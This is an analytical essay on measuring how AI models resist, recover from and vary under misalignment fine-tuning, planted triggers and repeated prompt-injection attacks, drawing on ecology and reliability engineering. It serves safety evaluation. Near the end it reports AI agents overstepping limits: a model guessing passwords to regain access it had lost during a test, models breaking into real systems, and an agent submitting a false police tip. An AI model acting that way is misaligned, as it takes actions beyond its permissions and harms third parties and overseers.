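A model that passes a test straight after repair may still be easier to damage again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the repair at first seemed fast and permanent. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent speed disappeared and the repaired model could become misaligned again. Repair data should therefore match the damaging data in length and format.

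Huang and colleagues looked for traces of earlier training in models whose behaviour had returned to baseline. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe replies, reversed the effect with unsafe ones, and chose checkpoints whose safety rates were within half a percentage point of the original model's. The original model gave the tokens of the safe replies a geometric mean probability of about 25%. The matched checkpoints gave them 32% after 128 steps of safe training and 35% after 1,024 steps. Models with more safe training also relearned the safe behaviour faster.

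The same thing happened with harmful advice, where a few steps of renewed training restored the misalignment after repair. It is less certain that the starting points matched in this comparison, because the test had only 44 prompts and the researchers accepted a difference of three percentage points. Still, a behavioural score can return to its reference value while the weights retain something that affects later training.

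Misbehaviour can also return without any more training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to about 0.1%. The rate was 0.41% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the original coding tasks. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

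Roughly ten answers out of 2,400 were still misaligned, most of them on two of the eight questions. The repair therefore removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the trigger. At a failure rate of 0.41%, an evaluator needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and has to guess the trigger first. Mixing the two kinds of data in one training run hid the problem more effectively. With 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests but 25% of the time with the coding prompt.

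Repair sometimes stops a planted trigger from working. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B complied with 92.7% of harmful requests containing a planted trigger phrase, and their one-example repair reduced this to zero. They measured whether the model refused openly harmful requests, while Dubiński and colleagues asked innocent questions and looked for malicious answers, so neither result shows what would happen in the other test.

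### Scoring damage and repair in training steps

An evaluator can save checkpoints throughout training and report two numbers. *Steps to damage* is the number of training steps on a stated harmful dataset needed to push the failure rate past a stated threshold. *Steps to repair* is the number of training steps on a stated repair dataset needed to bring a damaged model back within a stated margin of its reference state. Each measurement requires several training runs with different random seeds, and at least two consecutive checkpoints past the threshold. A control run on harmless data of the same length and format shows how much any further training would change the model.

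Here are invented results for two models, with damage defined as 20% misaligned answers and repair as 1% or less.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to damage | 400 | 400 |
| Steps to repair | 30 | 600 |
| Steps to damage after repair | 40 | 380 |
| Misaligned answers under a trigger after repair | 5% | 0% |

Model A is much easier to repair than model B, but after repair it is easier to damage again and still misbehaves under a trigger. A developer who can retrain a model whenever a problem appears may prefer A. If anyone can download and fine-tune the weights, the repaired B is safer.

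The 6,000 damaging examples were a whole training run, while the 140 repairing examples were the number after which the researchers found the model repaired. Misalignment may have appeared long before the 6,000th example, so these figures don't show that repair is 43 times easier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes the same problem in tests of models designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, where papers report the full length of an attack rather than how much of it was necessary.

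The test also has to run long enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the misalignment generally appeared after a model had learned the task. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method that blocked misalignment during training stopped working when training continued longer. A run of 500 steps without damage therefore gives only a lower bound on how much training the model can withstand.

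Steps from different studies aren't directly comparable either, because models, data, batch sizes and learning rates differ. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, 100 times higher than Huang and colleagues did for emergent misalignment in Llama, so each of Zhang's steps probably moved the weights much further. Even with identical settings, steps may not be comparable, because Bach and colleagues found that 3,000 examples can do very different amounts of damage depending on which examples are used.

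The number of steps needed to damage a model can't be assumed to predict the number needed to repair it. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, the two repair runs started from the same damaged models, so the number of steps to damage was the same for both, yet after 107 repair steps one had six times the misalignment rate of the other. Showing a predictive relationship would require repairing many models with the same data and finding that those that take more steps to damage consistently take more steps to repair, or consistently take fewer.

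## Testing whether the three properties are really separate

Resistance, recovery and variability have different definitions, but they could still be closely correlated, as a person's height and arm length are. If models that resisted attacks better always recovered faster and varied less, an evaluator could measure whichever property was easiest to measure and skip the rest. Testing this requires checking how the three properties correlate across many systems. Ecologists have studied such correlations for years, but AI researchers have barely started.

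### What theory predicts

The simplest model of a fluctuating system has one variable, *x*, the distance from equilibrium. At each step the system keeps a share ρ of that distance and receives a random push with variance σ²:

*x*(*t*+1) = ρ*x*(*t*) + noise

Once the fluctuations settle down, the variance *V* stays the same from one step to the next. That means *V* = ρ²*V* + σ², so

*V* = σ² / (1 − ρ²)

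| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap that closes at each step | 50% | 10% |
| Steps to close half the gap | 1 | 6.6 |
| Variance when undisturbed | 1.33σ² | 5.26σ² |
| Immediate drop from a 20-point pulse | 20 points | 20 points |
| Eventual drop from a press of 4 points per step | 8 points | 40 points |

The slower system varies more because the effect of each random push persists while new ones arrive. Here ρ affects recovery, variability and resistance to a press, but not the immediate response to a pulse. If every model had the same σ², an evaluator could work out how fast each one recovers just by watching its ordinary fluctuations.

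But σ² can differ between models. A system with ρ = 0.5 and about four times the noise variance fluctuates as much as one with ρ = 0.9. The correlation between consecutive values distinguishes them, because it equals ρ in this statistical model. An evaluator could calculate that correlation from undisturbed conversations and check whether it predicts recovery after a manipulation. If it did, the evaluator could avoid a lot of expensive testing. Random judge errors would make the estimate of ρ too low, since they add variance that doesn't carry over to the next turn.

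#### When a system has more than one part

*Resilience, reactivity and variability* (Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman, 2015) compares four measures of stability near an equilibrium. Each describes the worst case for one kind of disturbance, and all four have units of 1/time.

| Measure | Disturbance | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial resilience | One shock | Slowest rate of return at the start |
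| Stochastic invariability | Constant random noise | Half the inverse of the largest variance |
| Deterministic invariability | A regular oscillation | Inverse of the largest swing |
| Asymptotic resilience | One shock | Slowest rate of return in the long run |

With one variable, all four measures are equal. Arnoldi and colleagues prove that with several variables, the measures always follow the order of the table, from lowest to highest. The gaps between them depend on how the parts of the system affect each other.

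Their two-species example shows how a gap can arise. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of two species from their equilibrium numbers:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 2.5*y*

d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*x* − *y*

The long-run rate of return is 0.5, but the initial rate is −0.3, so the system can move further from equilibrium before it returns. If both species begin with an equal surplus, the extra *y* pushes *x* up faster than *x* falls by itself. Solving the equations from that starting point gives these distances from equilibrium.

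| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual distance | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Distance if it shrank at 0.5 throughout | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The measures can also rank the stability of two systems in opposite orders. In one example, as a consumer depletes its resource more heavily, the long-run rate of return rises while the other three measures fall. In another, the long-run rate stays the same as one species harms the other more, but it ends up about ten times larger than stochastic invariability.

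A conversation could easily behave like the two-species system. A user might get a model to accept a false premise that does no harm in the next reply but leads to unsafe advice three turns later. An evaluator who scored only the next reply would call the model resistant. Some of Kaplanski's text loops may have behaved this way, drifting to a new cluster only well after the insertion.

All of this theory assumes small disturbances near one equilibrium. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) adds measures for larger ones. The *minimal critical shock* is the distance to the nearest point on the rim of Holling's cup. *Basin stability* is the probability that the system returns from a disturbance drawn at random from a stated range. Basin stability is easier to apply to language models, because an evaluator can draw attacks at random from a fixed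 collection and count how many conversations return.

### What field studies found

Hillebrand, Langenheder and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposing multiple dimensions of stability in global change experiments*, measured several stability properties in the same experiments. They filled large plastic bags with lake or river water and its plankton, then reduced the light. In three Swedish lakes, they darkened the water in the bags with humic substances and followed it for 32 days. In Austria, they used shading or sediment to reduce the light reaching three plankton communities, which they followed for about 20 days. Undisturbed bags served as controls.

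They use "resilience" for the speed of return and "recovery" for how close the bag was to its control at the end. Their "temporal stability" is how little a disturbed bag fluctuated around its own recovery trend, so it doesn't measure how much an undisturbed bag varies. The correlations cover 42 independent experimental units.

| Pair of properties | Biomass | Species composition |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance and speed of return | −0.65 | −0.01 |
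| Resistance and final recovery | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Speed of return and final recovery | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Resistance and temporal stability | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Speed of return and temporal stability | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Final recovery and temporal stability | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The two columns come from the same bags, but they differ in which properties are associated with each other. Biomass had mostly recovered by the end, while the mix of species generally kept moving away from the controls. Similarly, a language model's safety score could recover while, for example, the topic or tone of its replies kept drifting.

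Grassland studies disagree about how resistance and recovery are related. In *Multidimensional responses of grassland stability to eutrophication*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared fertilised and unfertilised plots at 55 sites on five continents, with at least four years of data from each site. They measured resistance during unusually dry or wet growing seasons, recovery a year later, and steadiness over the whole period. In unfertilised plots, only four of the ten pairs of measures were significantly correlated for biomass, four for species composition and two for the number of species. Resistance and recovery were generally negatively correlated for biomass and composition, but not for the number of species.

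The satellite study of Inner Mongolia, *Fast seasonal growth promotes regional stability by strengthening local temporal stability*, found a strong negative correlation between resistance and recovery in all three steppe types and at all three map resolutions. At the coarsest resolution, two steppe types had only 16 drought observations each.

On the Tibetan Plateau, however, the average correlation was almost exactly zero. In *Increasing connections among temporal invariability, resistance and resilience of alpine grasslands*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used satellite measurements of greenness to compare 2000–2008 with 2009–2017.

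| Pair of properties | 2000–2008 | 2009–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness and resistance | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Steadiness and speed of return | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Resistance and speed of return | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The correlations average near zero, but they are negative in the east and positive in the west. The link between steadiness and speed of return is weak, but it has the sign that the ρ model predicts. It could be weak because the strength of weather disturbances, which corresponds to σ² in the model, differs between grasslands.

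Yang and colleagues also summarise the correlations in one number, the *dimensionality* of stability. They treat the correlations as the shape of an ellipsoid. If all the properties vary independently, it is a sphere and scores 1, and if they all rise and fall together, it is as thin as a cigar and scores close to 0. For three properties that all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the formula reduces to

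(1 − *r*) / (1 + 2*r*)

Dimensionality fell from 0.61 to 0.55 between the two periods. By this formula, the typical correlation rose from about 0.18 to 0.21, so the properties were still mostly separate.

How separate the properties are can also depend on the type of disturbance. In *The dimensionality of stability depends on disturbance type*, Radchuk, De Laender and colleagues (2019) simulated five communities, from grassland to wild boar infected with swine fever. They removed individuals at random, by location or by rarity of species, at four intensities. The type of removal changed the dimensionality for single species but not for whole communities, and intensity affected neither. A correlation found with one type of attack on language models may therefore not hold for another.

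A correlation near zero doesn't always mean that two properties are unrelated. In *Functional thresholds alter the relationship of plant resistance and recovery to drought*, the grass *Dactylis* generally recovered more strongly the less it had resisted. *Plantago*, a broad-leaved herb, recovered best at intermediate resistance. A straight line fitted to that pattern could be almost flat, so it helps to plot the data before calculating anything.

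### When two measures share a number

Some of these correlations would appear even if resistance and recovery had nothing to do with each other. Suppose an evaluator measures a score before, during and after a disturbance, and calculates

resistance = during / before

recovery = after / during

If the judge happens to score the middle reply too low, resistance looks worse than it is and recovery looks better. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. Let *b*, *d* and *a* be the random errors in the three logged scores, independent and each with variance *v*. The error in resistance is *d* − *b* and the error in recovery is *a* − *d*, so

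covariance = −*v*

variance of each = 2*v*

correlation = −*v* / 2*v* = −0.5

Noise alone therefore gives a correlation of −0.5, which looks just like a trade-off. If the evaluator averages *n* independent scores before the disturbance and *n* after it, but has only one score during it, the correlation from noise becomes −*n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches −1 as *n* grows.

*Long‐Term Temporal Divergence in Post‐Drought Resilience Decline*, a study of deciduous and evergreen trees, uses these two ratios to compare growth before, during and after droughts. It averages growth over two to eight years before and after each drought. If yearly growth were pure noise and each drought lasted one year, the correlation between the two ratios would be −0.67 with two-year averages and −0.89 with eight-year averages.

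The grassland studies in Inner Mongolia and on five continents use a different pair of formulas for biomass, with the same problem. Let *D* be the distance from normal in the extreme year and *D*′ the distance a year later:

resistance = normal level / *D*

recovery = *D* / *D*′

If *D* and *D*′ are independent and equally variable on a log scale, and the normal level is known accurately, the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71. So a grassland whose biomass fluctuated at random and didn't respond to drought would still seem to show a trade-off between resistance and recovery.

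| Study system | Reported relation | Could the formulas create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton biomass | −0.65 | Yes, because a larger drop gives a steeper return |
| Grasslands on five continents | Negative for biomass and composition, none for number of species | Yes, because both measures contain the extreme season |
| Inner Mongolia | Strongly negative | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tibetan Plateau | About zero | Less likely, because the measures don't share a ratio |

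The plankton result needs a separate explanation because Hillebrand and colleagues measured the speed of return as the slope of the gap over time. If every bag closed the same percentage of its gap each day, the bags with the largest gaps would have the steepest slopes, and the correlation between resistance and speed of return would be −1. Their simulations also predicted a negative correlation, and they acknowledge that some of the links follow from the definitions. Pimm's rate *k* avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the displacement.

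In Tibet, Yang and colleagues measured resistance by how strongly greenness responded to the weather, and speed of return by how much of the previous month's greenness carried over, which is close to estimating ρ. Both numbers come from one regression, so their errors may still be related, but neither is used to calculate the other.

The trade-offs may still be real. In their grassland study, Chen and colleagues applied the same formulas to the number of species and found no trade-off, so the formulas don't always produce one. But zero is the wrong baseline for the results. Their finding that steadier grasslands were also more resistant has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the years used to measure steadiness include the extreme ones.

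A late first measurement pushes the correlation the other way. In *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability*, Mentges, Clark and colleagues (2024) simulated two species, one growing five times faster than the other, that each lost 80% of their biomass, from 50 to 10. By their growth equation, four time units later the fast species would be at 32 and the slow one at 14. An ecologist who took the first sample then would think the fast species was more resistant as well as quicker to recover, although the disturbance hit both equally. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to leave several unscored turns between the manipulation and the first scored reply.

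### The evidence across language models

For language models, most of the evidence is about whether accuracy predicts robustness. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that performance explains 92.4% of the variance in robustness, which it measures by how consistent a model's outputs are across test configurations. A separate robustness score therefore seems to add little.

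Some of that relation is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right will nearly always be consistent. The paper compares the models' consistency with that of random answers with a similar success rate. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the random answers were consistent only 33–54% of the time, while the models reached 81–94%. But the models' accuracy ranged only from 95% to 97%, so someone choosing between them for that task would learn much more from consistency than from accuracy. The overall correlation is probably so high partly because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

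*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the correlation between accuracy and consistency can change sign with model size. Across paraphrased questions, it was 0.79 in models with 16 to 150 billion parameters but −0.51 in smaller ones. The smaller models may look consistent because they fail reliably, which could explain the negative correlation and can also happen with weak agents.

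Agent tests hint that the properties are separate, but the results are easy to overinterpret. *Claw-Eval* (2026) injected errors into agents' tasks and compared two scores. *Pass@3* counts a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and *Pass^3* counts it only if all three do. In a set of additional models, the errors lowered Pass@3 by an average of 3.1 points and Pass^3 by 9.3. The paper concludes that agents mostly keep their peak ability but become less consistent.

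A single change could produce both numbers. If every task's success rate fell from 67% to 59%, Pass@3 would fall by 3.3 points and Pass^3 by 9.5. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this isn't exactly what happened, but the gap between the scores could exist even if consistency isn't a separate property. UndoBench gives a stronger hint of separate properties, since its two commercial models completed most tasks when there was no fault but usually failed to recover from one.

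Even resistance may not be a single property. Chan and colleagues conclude that the ranking of perturbations by damage is only partly the same across models. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models on consistency and robustness, but their fault score combines resistance with recovery. None of these studies estimates resistance, recovery and variability separately in the same set of models, so they don't show how closely the three are related.

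### How to run the test

Testing whether the properties are separate mainly requires many models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the two properties could trade off weakly or be nearly the same. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 models. These figures assume that the models are independent, which ten versions of Llama would not be. The evaluator should include several model families and check whether the correlation also holds within each family.

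Each property needs its own runs, so that one unlucky score can't affect two measures. The definitions also have to be free of shared quantities, because separate runs remove shared errors but not a shared formula. One design that does both is:

1. For each model, find the attack strength that lowers the safety score by 20 points. That strength measures resistance.
2. In new runs at that strength, measure how many turns the model takes to close half the gap. This measures recovery from the same displacement in every model.
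3. In a third set of runs, with no attack, measure run-to-run and turn-to-turn variability.

The weakness of this design is that more resistant models receive stronger attacks, and a longer hostile message that stays in the context may slow recovery. Repeating step 2 with the same attack for every model would show how much this matters. The evaluator should score the first reply after the attack in every run to avoid the late-measurement problem.

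Noise has the opposite effect once the measures share nothing, because it pulls correlations towards zero and makes properties look more separate than they are. The standard correction uses each measure's *reliability*, the share of its variance between models that isn't error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the measures of two properties each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the properties appears as 0.4. One can estimate reliability by splitting the runs for a property into two halves and correlating the results across models. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full set is about 2*h*/(1 + *h*). When reliability is very low, the test can't show whether the properties are separate.

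General ability could drive all three properties, as growth rate does in the simulations by Mentges and colleagues. Comparing models of similar accuracy would show whether the properties are still correlated. Running the whole analysis on simulated models with unrelated properties would show whether the method itself creates correlations.

If the corrected correlation between two properties is 0.95, one explains about 90% of the variance in the other, and a quick test of one could reasonably replace a slow test of the other when ranking models. At 0.7, about half the variance remains unexplained, and it makes sense to report both properties. Either result applies only to the kinds of attack and the scores used in the test.

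### Didn't engineers already know this?

A reliability engineer might object that none of this requires ecology. Engineers have long distinguished how often a machine fails from how long it takes to repair. They also deliberately combine the two into *availability*, the share of time a system works. A server that runs for 99 hours between one-hour repairs has the same 99% availability as one that runs for 990 hours between ten-hour repairs.

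Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this tradition to AI. They use the four groups from Rabanser and colleagues (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and add *recoverability* and *governability* (whether people can audit and constrain a system over time). Three of the six closely match the ecological terms.

| Ecological property | Engineering dimension | Questions the engineers ask |
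|---|---|---|
| Variability | Consistency | Do repeated runs reach the same outcome in a similar way? |
| Resistance | Robustness | How does performance change with rewording, tool failures or new data formats? |
| Recovery | Recoverability | Can someone detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how quickly? |

The objection is mostly right, and for agents the engineering vocabulary is better. It divides recovery into the time to detect a failure and the time to repair it, which ecologists rarely need to do because ecosystems recover without a detection step. It also covers rollback and the severity of failures. Pan and colleagues insist that a reliability claim specify what counts as a failure, the operating conditions and the evidence, which is close to what Grimm and Wissel asked of ecologists in 1997.

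Ecology is more useful than engineering for conversations, where a model may return to acceptable behaviour without anyone repairing it. Ecologists are also used to systems that reliably return to a bad state, as fine-tuned models sometimes do, whereas engineers usually aim to restore the working state. The engineering categories also partly overlap, since a successful retry after a tool failure could count towards both robustness and recoverability.

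Neither vocabulary shows whether the properties vary separately in language models. Pan and colleagues illustrate their methods with self-driving cars, a classifier and a simulation of perception errors, but these examples don't test whether consistent or robust agents also recover well.

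## Which distinctions change a safety decision

Measuring resistance, recovery and variability separately takes more work than measuring a single score. The extra work is worthwhile only if the results could change a decision, such as whether to release a model, limit retries or give an agent a payment tool. Whether they could change it depends on the kind of harm and how many chances an attacker gets. Hypothetical models illustrate this well because we can calculate exactly how often they would fail.

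### An attacker who can retry

In the variance split, model A fails 10% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. Suppose an attacker wants an answer to one particular harmful request and keeps sending it until the model complies. The attacker's chance of success within *n* tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ against model A but stays at 10% against model B.

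| Tries (invented models) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Limiting users to three tries would protect model A from most of these attacks but do nothing for model B, whose developer has to fix the failing prompts instead.

Model A is easier to fix for ordinary users, who aren't trying to make it fail. If the software generates three replies and complies only when at least two of them do, model A's failure rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, while model B's stays at 10%. With this fix, an attacker with 50 tries would still succeed against model A 76% of the time. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model often fail together, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. Model B is the extreme case, where extra copies add no protection.

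These results assume that the tries are independent, that the attacker can recognise success, and that the attacker needs an answer to one particular request. If the attacker would accept any harmful answer and sends 50 different prompts chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is 99.5% for both models, so the distinction no longer matters. It also matters less if model B's failures depend on wording, because an attacker can rephrase a request to find a version that works.

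### Failing less often or recovering faster

For long conversations, let *a* be the onset rate and *r* the chance per turn that an unsafe model returns to safe replies. If both stay constant, the share of unsafe turns, *u*, settles where as many conversations become unsafe on each turn as become safe again:

(1 − *u*)*a* = *ur*

*u* = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

Here are two more invented models, which both start out safe.

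| Invented figures | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Onset rate per turn | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of return per turn | 50% | 5% |
| Average length of an unsafe stretch | 2 turns | 20 turns |
| Unsafe at turn 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Unsafe at turn 4 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Unsafe at turn 20 | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Unsafe in the long run | 3.8% | 16.7% |

Model D starts to fail half as often as model C, but in the long run it is unsafe more than four times as often because it takes much longer to recover. In conversations of six turns or fewer, D still has fewer unsafe turns on average. A developer whose users mostly ask one or two questions should therefore prefer D, while one whose users talk for hours should prefer C.

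Rearranging the formula gives the long-run odds of an unsafe turn, *u*/(1 − *u*), as *a*/*r*. Halving the onset rate *a* or doubling the chance of return *r* therefore halves those odds. Model D has half of C's onset rate but a tenth of its chance of return, so its odds of an unsafe turn are five times as high.

Now suppose a single unsafe turn does irreversible harm, such as revealing a secret. Recovery can't undo that harm, so the chance of harm over 20 turns is 1 − (1 − *a*)²⁰. This is 33% for model C and 18% for model D, so D is again the safer model.

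Few kinds of unsafe reply do irreversible harm every time. If each unsafe turn has only some chance of causing such harm, a model that stays unsafe for longer is more likely to cause it.

| Chance that an unsafe turn does irreversible harm (invented) | Model C, harm within 20 turns | Model D, harm within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| 25% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 100% | 33.2% | 18.2% |

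The models' ranking changes when about 25% of unsafe turns cause permanent harm. If only 10% do, the faster-recovering model is still the better choice, even though the harm can't be undone. Recovery is irrelevant only when nearly every unsafe turn causes the harm.

The weakest assumption is that the rates are constant. Some conversations may be much more likely to fail than others, which might explain Salmani and Lewis's results. Pan and colleagues cite a survival analysis of adversarial dialogues in which abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer. The chance of returning to safe behavior may also fall the longer a model has been unsafe, because more of its own unsafe replies are in the context.

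An attacker can also change the return rate, *r*. A rate measured after a single manipulative message overstates recovery when a user repeats the manipulation each time the model recovers, so the evaluator should use the rate from the press arm for such users.

### Matching the measure to the harm

These comparisons suggest choosing what to measure by the type of harm. *Repeatable* harm is small and separate each time, like a rude reply. *Accumulating* harm grows with every unsafe turn, as when a chatbot keeps encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine. *Irreversible* harm is permanent from the first instance, as when a private document is published.

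| Type of harm | No attacker | Attacker with one try | Attacker with many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Average failure rate in ordinary use | Resistance at the expected strength of attack | Run-to-run variability under attack, which shows how much retries help |
| Accumulating | Onset rate and recovery together | Resistance and time to return together | Share of unsafe turns while the pressure continues |
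| Irreversible | Onset rate, multiplied by the amount of use | Resistance to the strongest plausible attack | Success within the attacker's whole budget |

When harm accumulates over unsafe turns, the expected number of such turns per attack is the share of conversations displaced multiplied by the average time to return. Suppose an attack displaces one model in 10% of conversations for 20 turns each, and another in 40% of conversations for two turns each. The first model averages 2 unsafe turns per attack and the second 0.8, even though the second has the higher attack success rate. A lasting escape, like those in Kaplanski's text loops, has no measurable time to return, so the harm depends on how long the conversation lasts.

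The row on irreversible damage applies when nearly every failure causes such damage. If only some failures do, the time a model spends unsafe also matters, as it did for models C and D.

The requirement in the bottom right cell is the hardest to meet by testing. In a June 2026 blog post about 6,000 failed attempts to attack an AI system, Willison (2026) agrees that training has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of runs), 6,000 failures are good evidence that the success rate for similar attempts is below about 0.05%. At 0.05%, an attacker would still need only about 1,400 independent tries for an even chance of success, and a better attacker would need fewer. The safer decision is often to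 withhold the irreversible action, or to require a person to approve it, whatever the test result.

### What system cards report about repeated attempts

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how they tested it. Some cards report how attack success grows with the number of attempts, mostly for *prompt injection*. In this type of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

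Anthropic's system cards give the most detail. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports its predecessor's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers two later models.

| Model and test | Number of attempts | Attack success |
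|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
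| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Gray Swan has run more than one test of this kind, so the Opus 4.5 rows aren't necessarily comparable with the last two.

The Opus 4.5 results lie between models A and B. If every target had the same 4.7% chance of being breached on each independent attempt, the attack success rate would reach 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. If the same targets were always breached, it would stay at 4.7%. The results fit a simple mixture well, in which 63% of targets have a 7.5% chance of being breached on each attempt and the other 37% are never breached. This mixture predicts success rates of 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0% after one, ten and 100 attempts. The fit isn't proof, because choosing two quantities to fit three numbers leaves only one number to check. But if the mixture is roughly right, limiting retries would help with most targets, and more than a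 third would need no limit.

Opus 4.6's computer-use results also suggest a mixture of easier and harder targets. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed against every target, yet about a fifth of targets had no successful attack. The results without safeguards include only two data points, so fitting a mixture would leave no data to test it. The success rate within ten attempts would show how quickly the risk rises, which a developer needs to know before setting a retry limit.

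None of these curves measures run-to-run variability by itself, because that would require resending one fixed attack.

Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared documents four developers had published by spring 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. VentureBeat found no prompt-injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models, and Meta's test had no figures for repeated attempts. A buyer whose agent reads email from strangers can't tell from a single score how well the agent would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

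Results also depend on the system tested. In one evaluation without safeguards, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did better than either, at 0.93%. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is good evidence that attacks would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

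#### What the attack figures leave out

If a hidden instruction makes one agent forward a single private email and another forward the whole inbox, each counts as one successful attack. Reporting results from more attempts measures resistance better but still doesn't measure recovery.

In a contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. A user who doesn't notice an attack can't stop the agent or undo what it did, so recovery depends on the agent recovering unaided or on someone else finding the damage.

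The Opus 5 card also describes some of what the model does after something goes wrong. Pilot users told Anthropic that the model made overconfident claims and often retracted them theatrically. A retraction is a kind of recovery, but these reports don't give the share of wrong claims that the model retracted or how quickly it did so. In another case, an evaluation accidentally logged an intermediate version of the model out of a service. The model guessed common passwords and eventually found another way in that had been left open. A test that scored only whether the model regained access would count this as a recovery, even though the right response was to stop.

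Developers could measure recovery with little extra work, using the attacks they already run. When an injection succeeds, they could let the test continue and record how many harmful actions follow, whether the agent stops by itself, and whether it tells the user.

### The false police tip

Harm can also continue after the session that caused it ends. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks it had made up for randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

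| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the false tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |

Nobody had attacked the model, so its attack success rate is irrelevant here. ABC News quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The relevant test would have been to run the same task undisturbed on a copy of the site and check what the agent submitted.

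Whether the model's behaviour recovers has little bearing on the harm either. Even if Haiku behaved perfectly on every later page, the tip would still have been in the police records. As with the duplicate charges in UndoBench, the evaluator has to check the outside world as well as the agent's next action. Anthropic describes a similar limit in its September assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, but stopping doesn't undo access already gained.

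The harm in Philadelphia seems to have been small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. ABC News adds that officials did not explain why. The outcome therefore depended on a filter outside Anthropic's control. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic groups the submission of sensitive forms with three other kinds of unintended action and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

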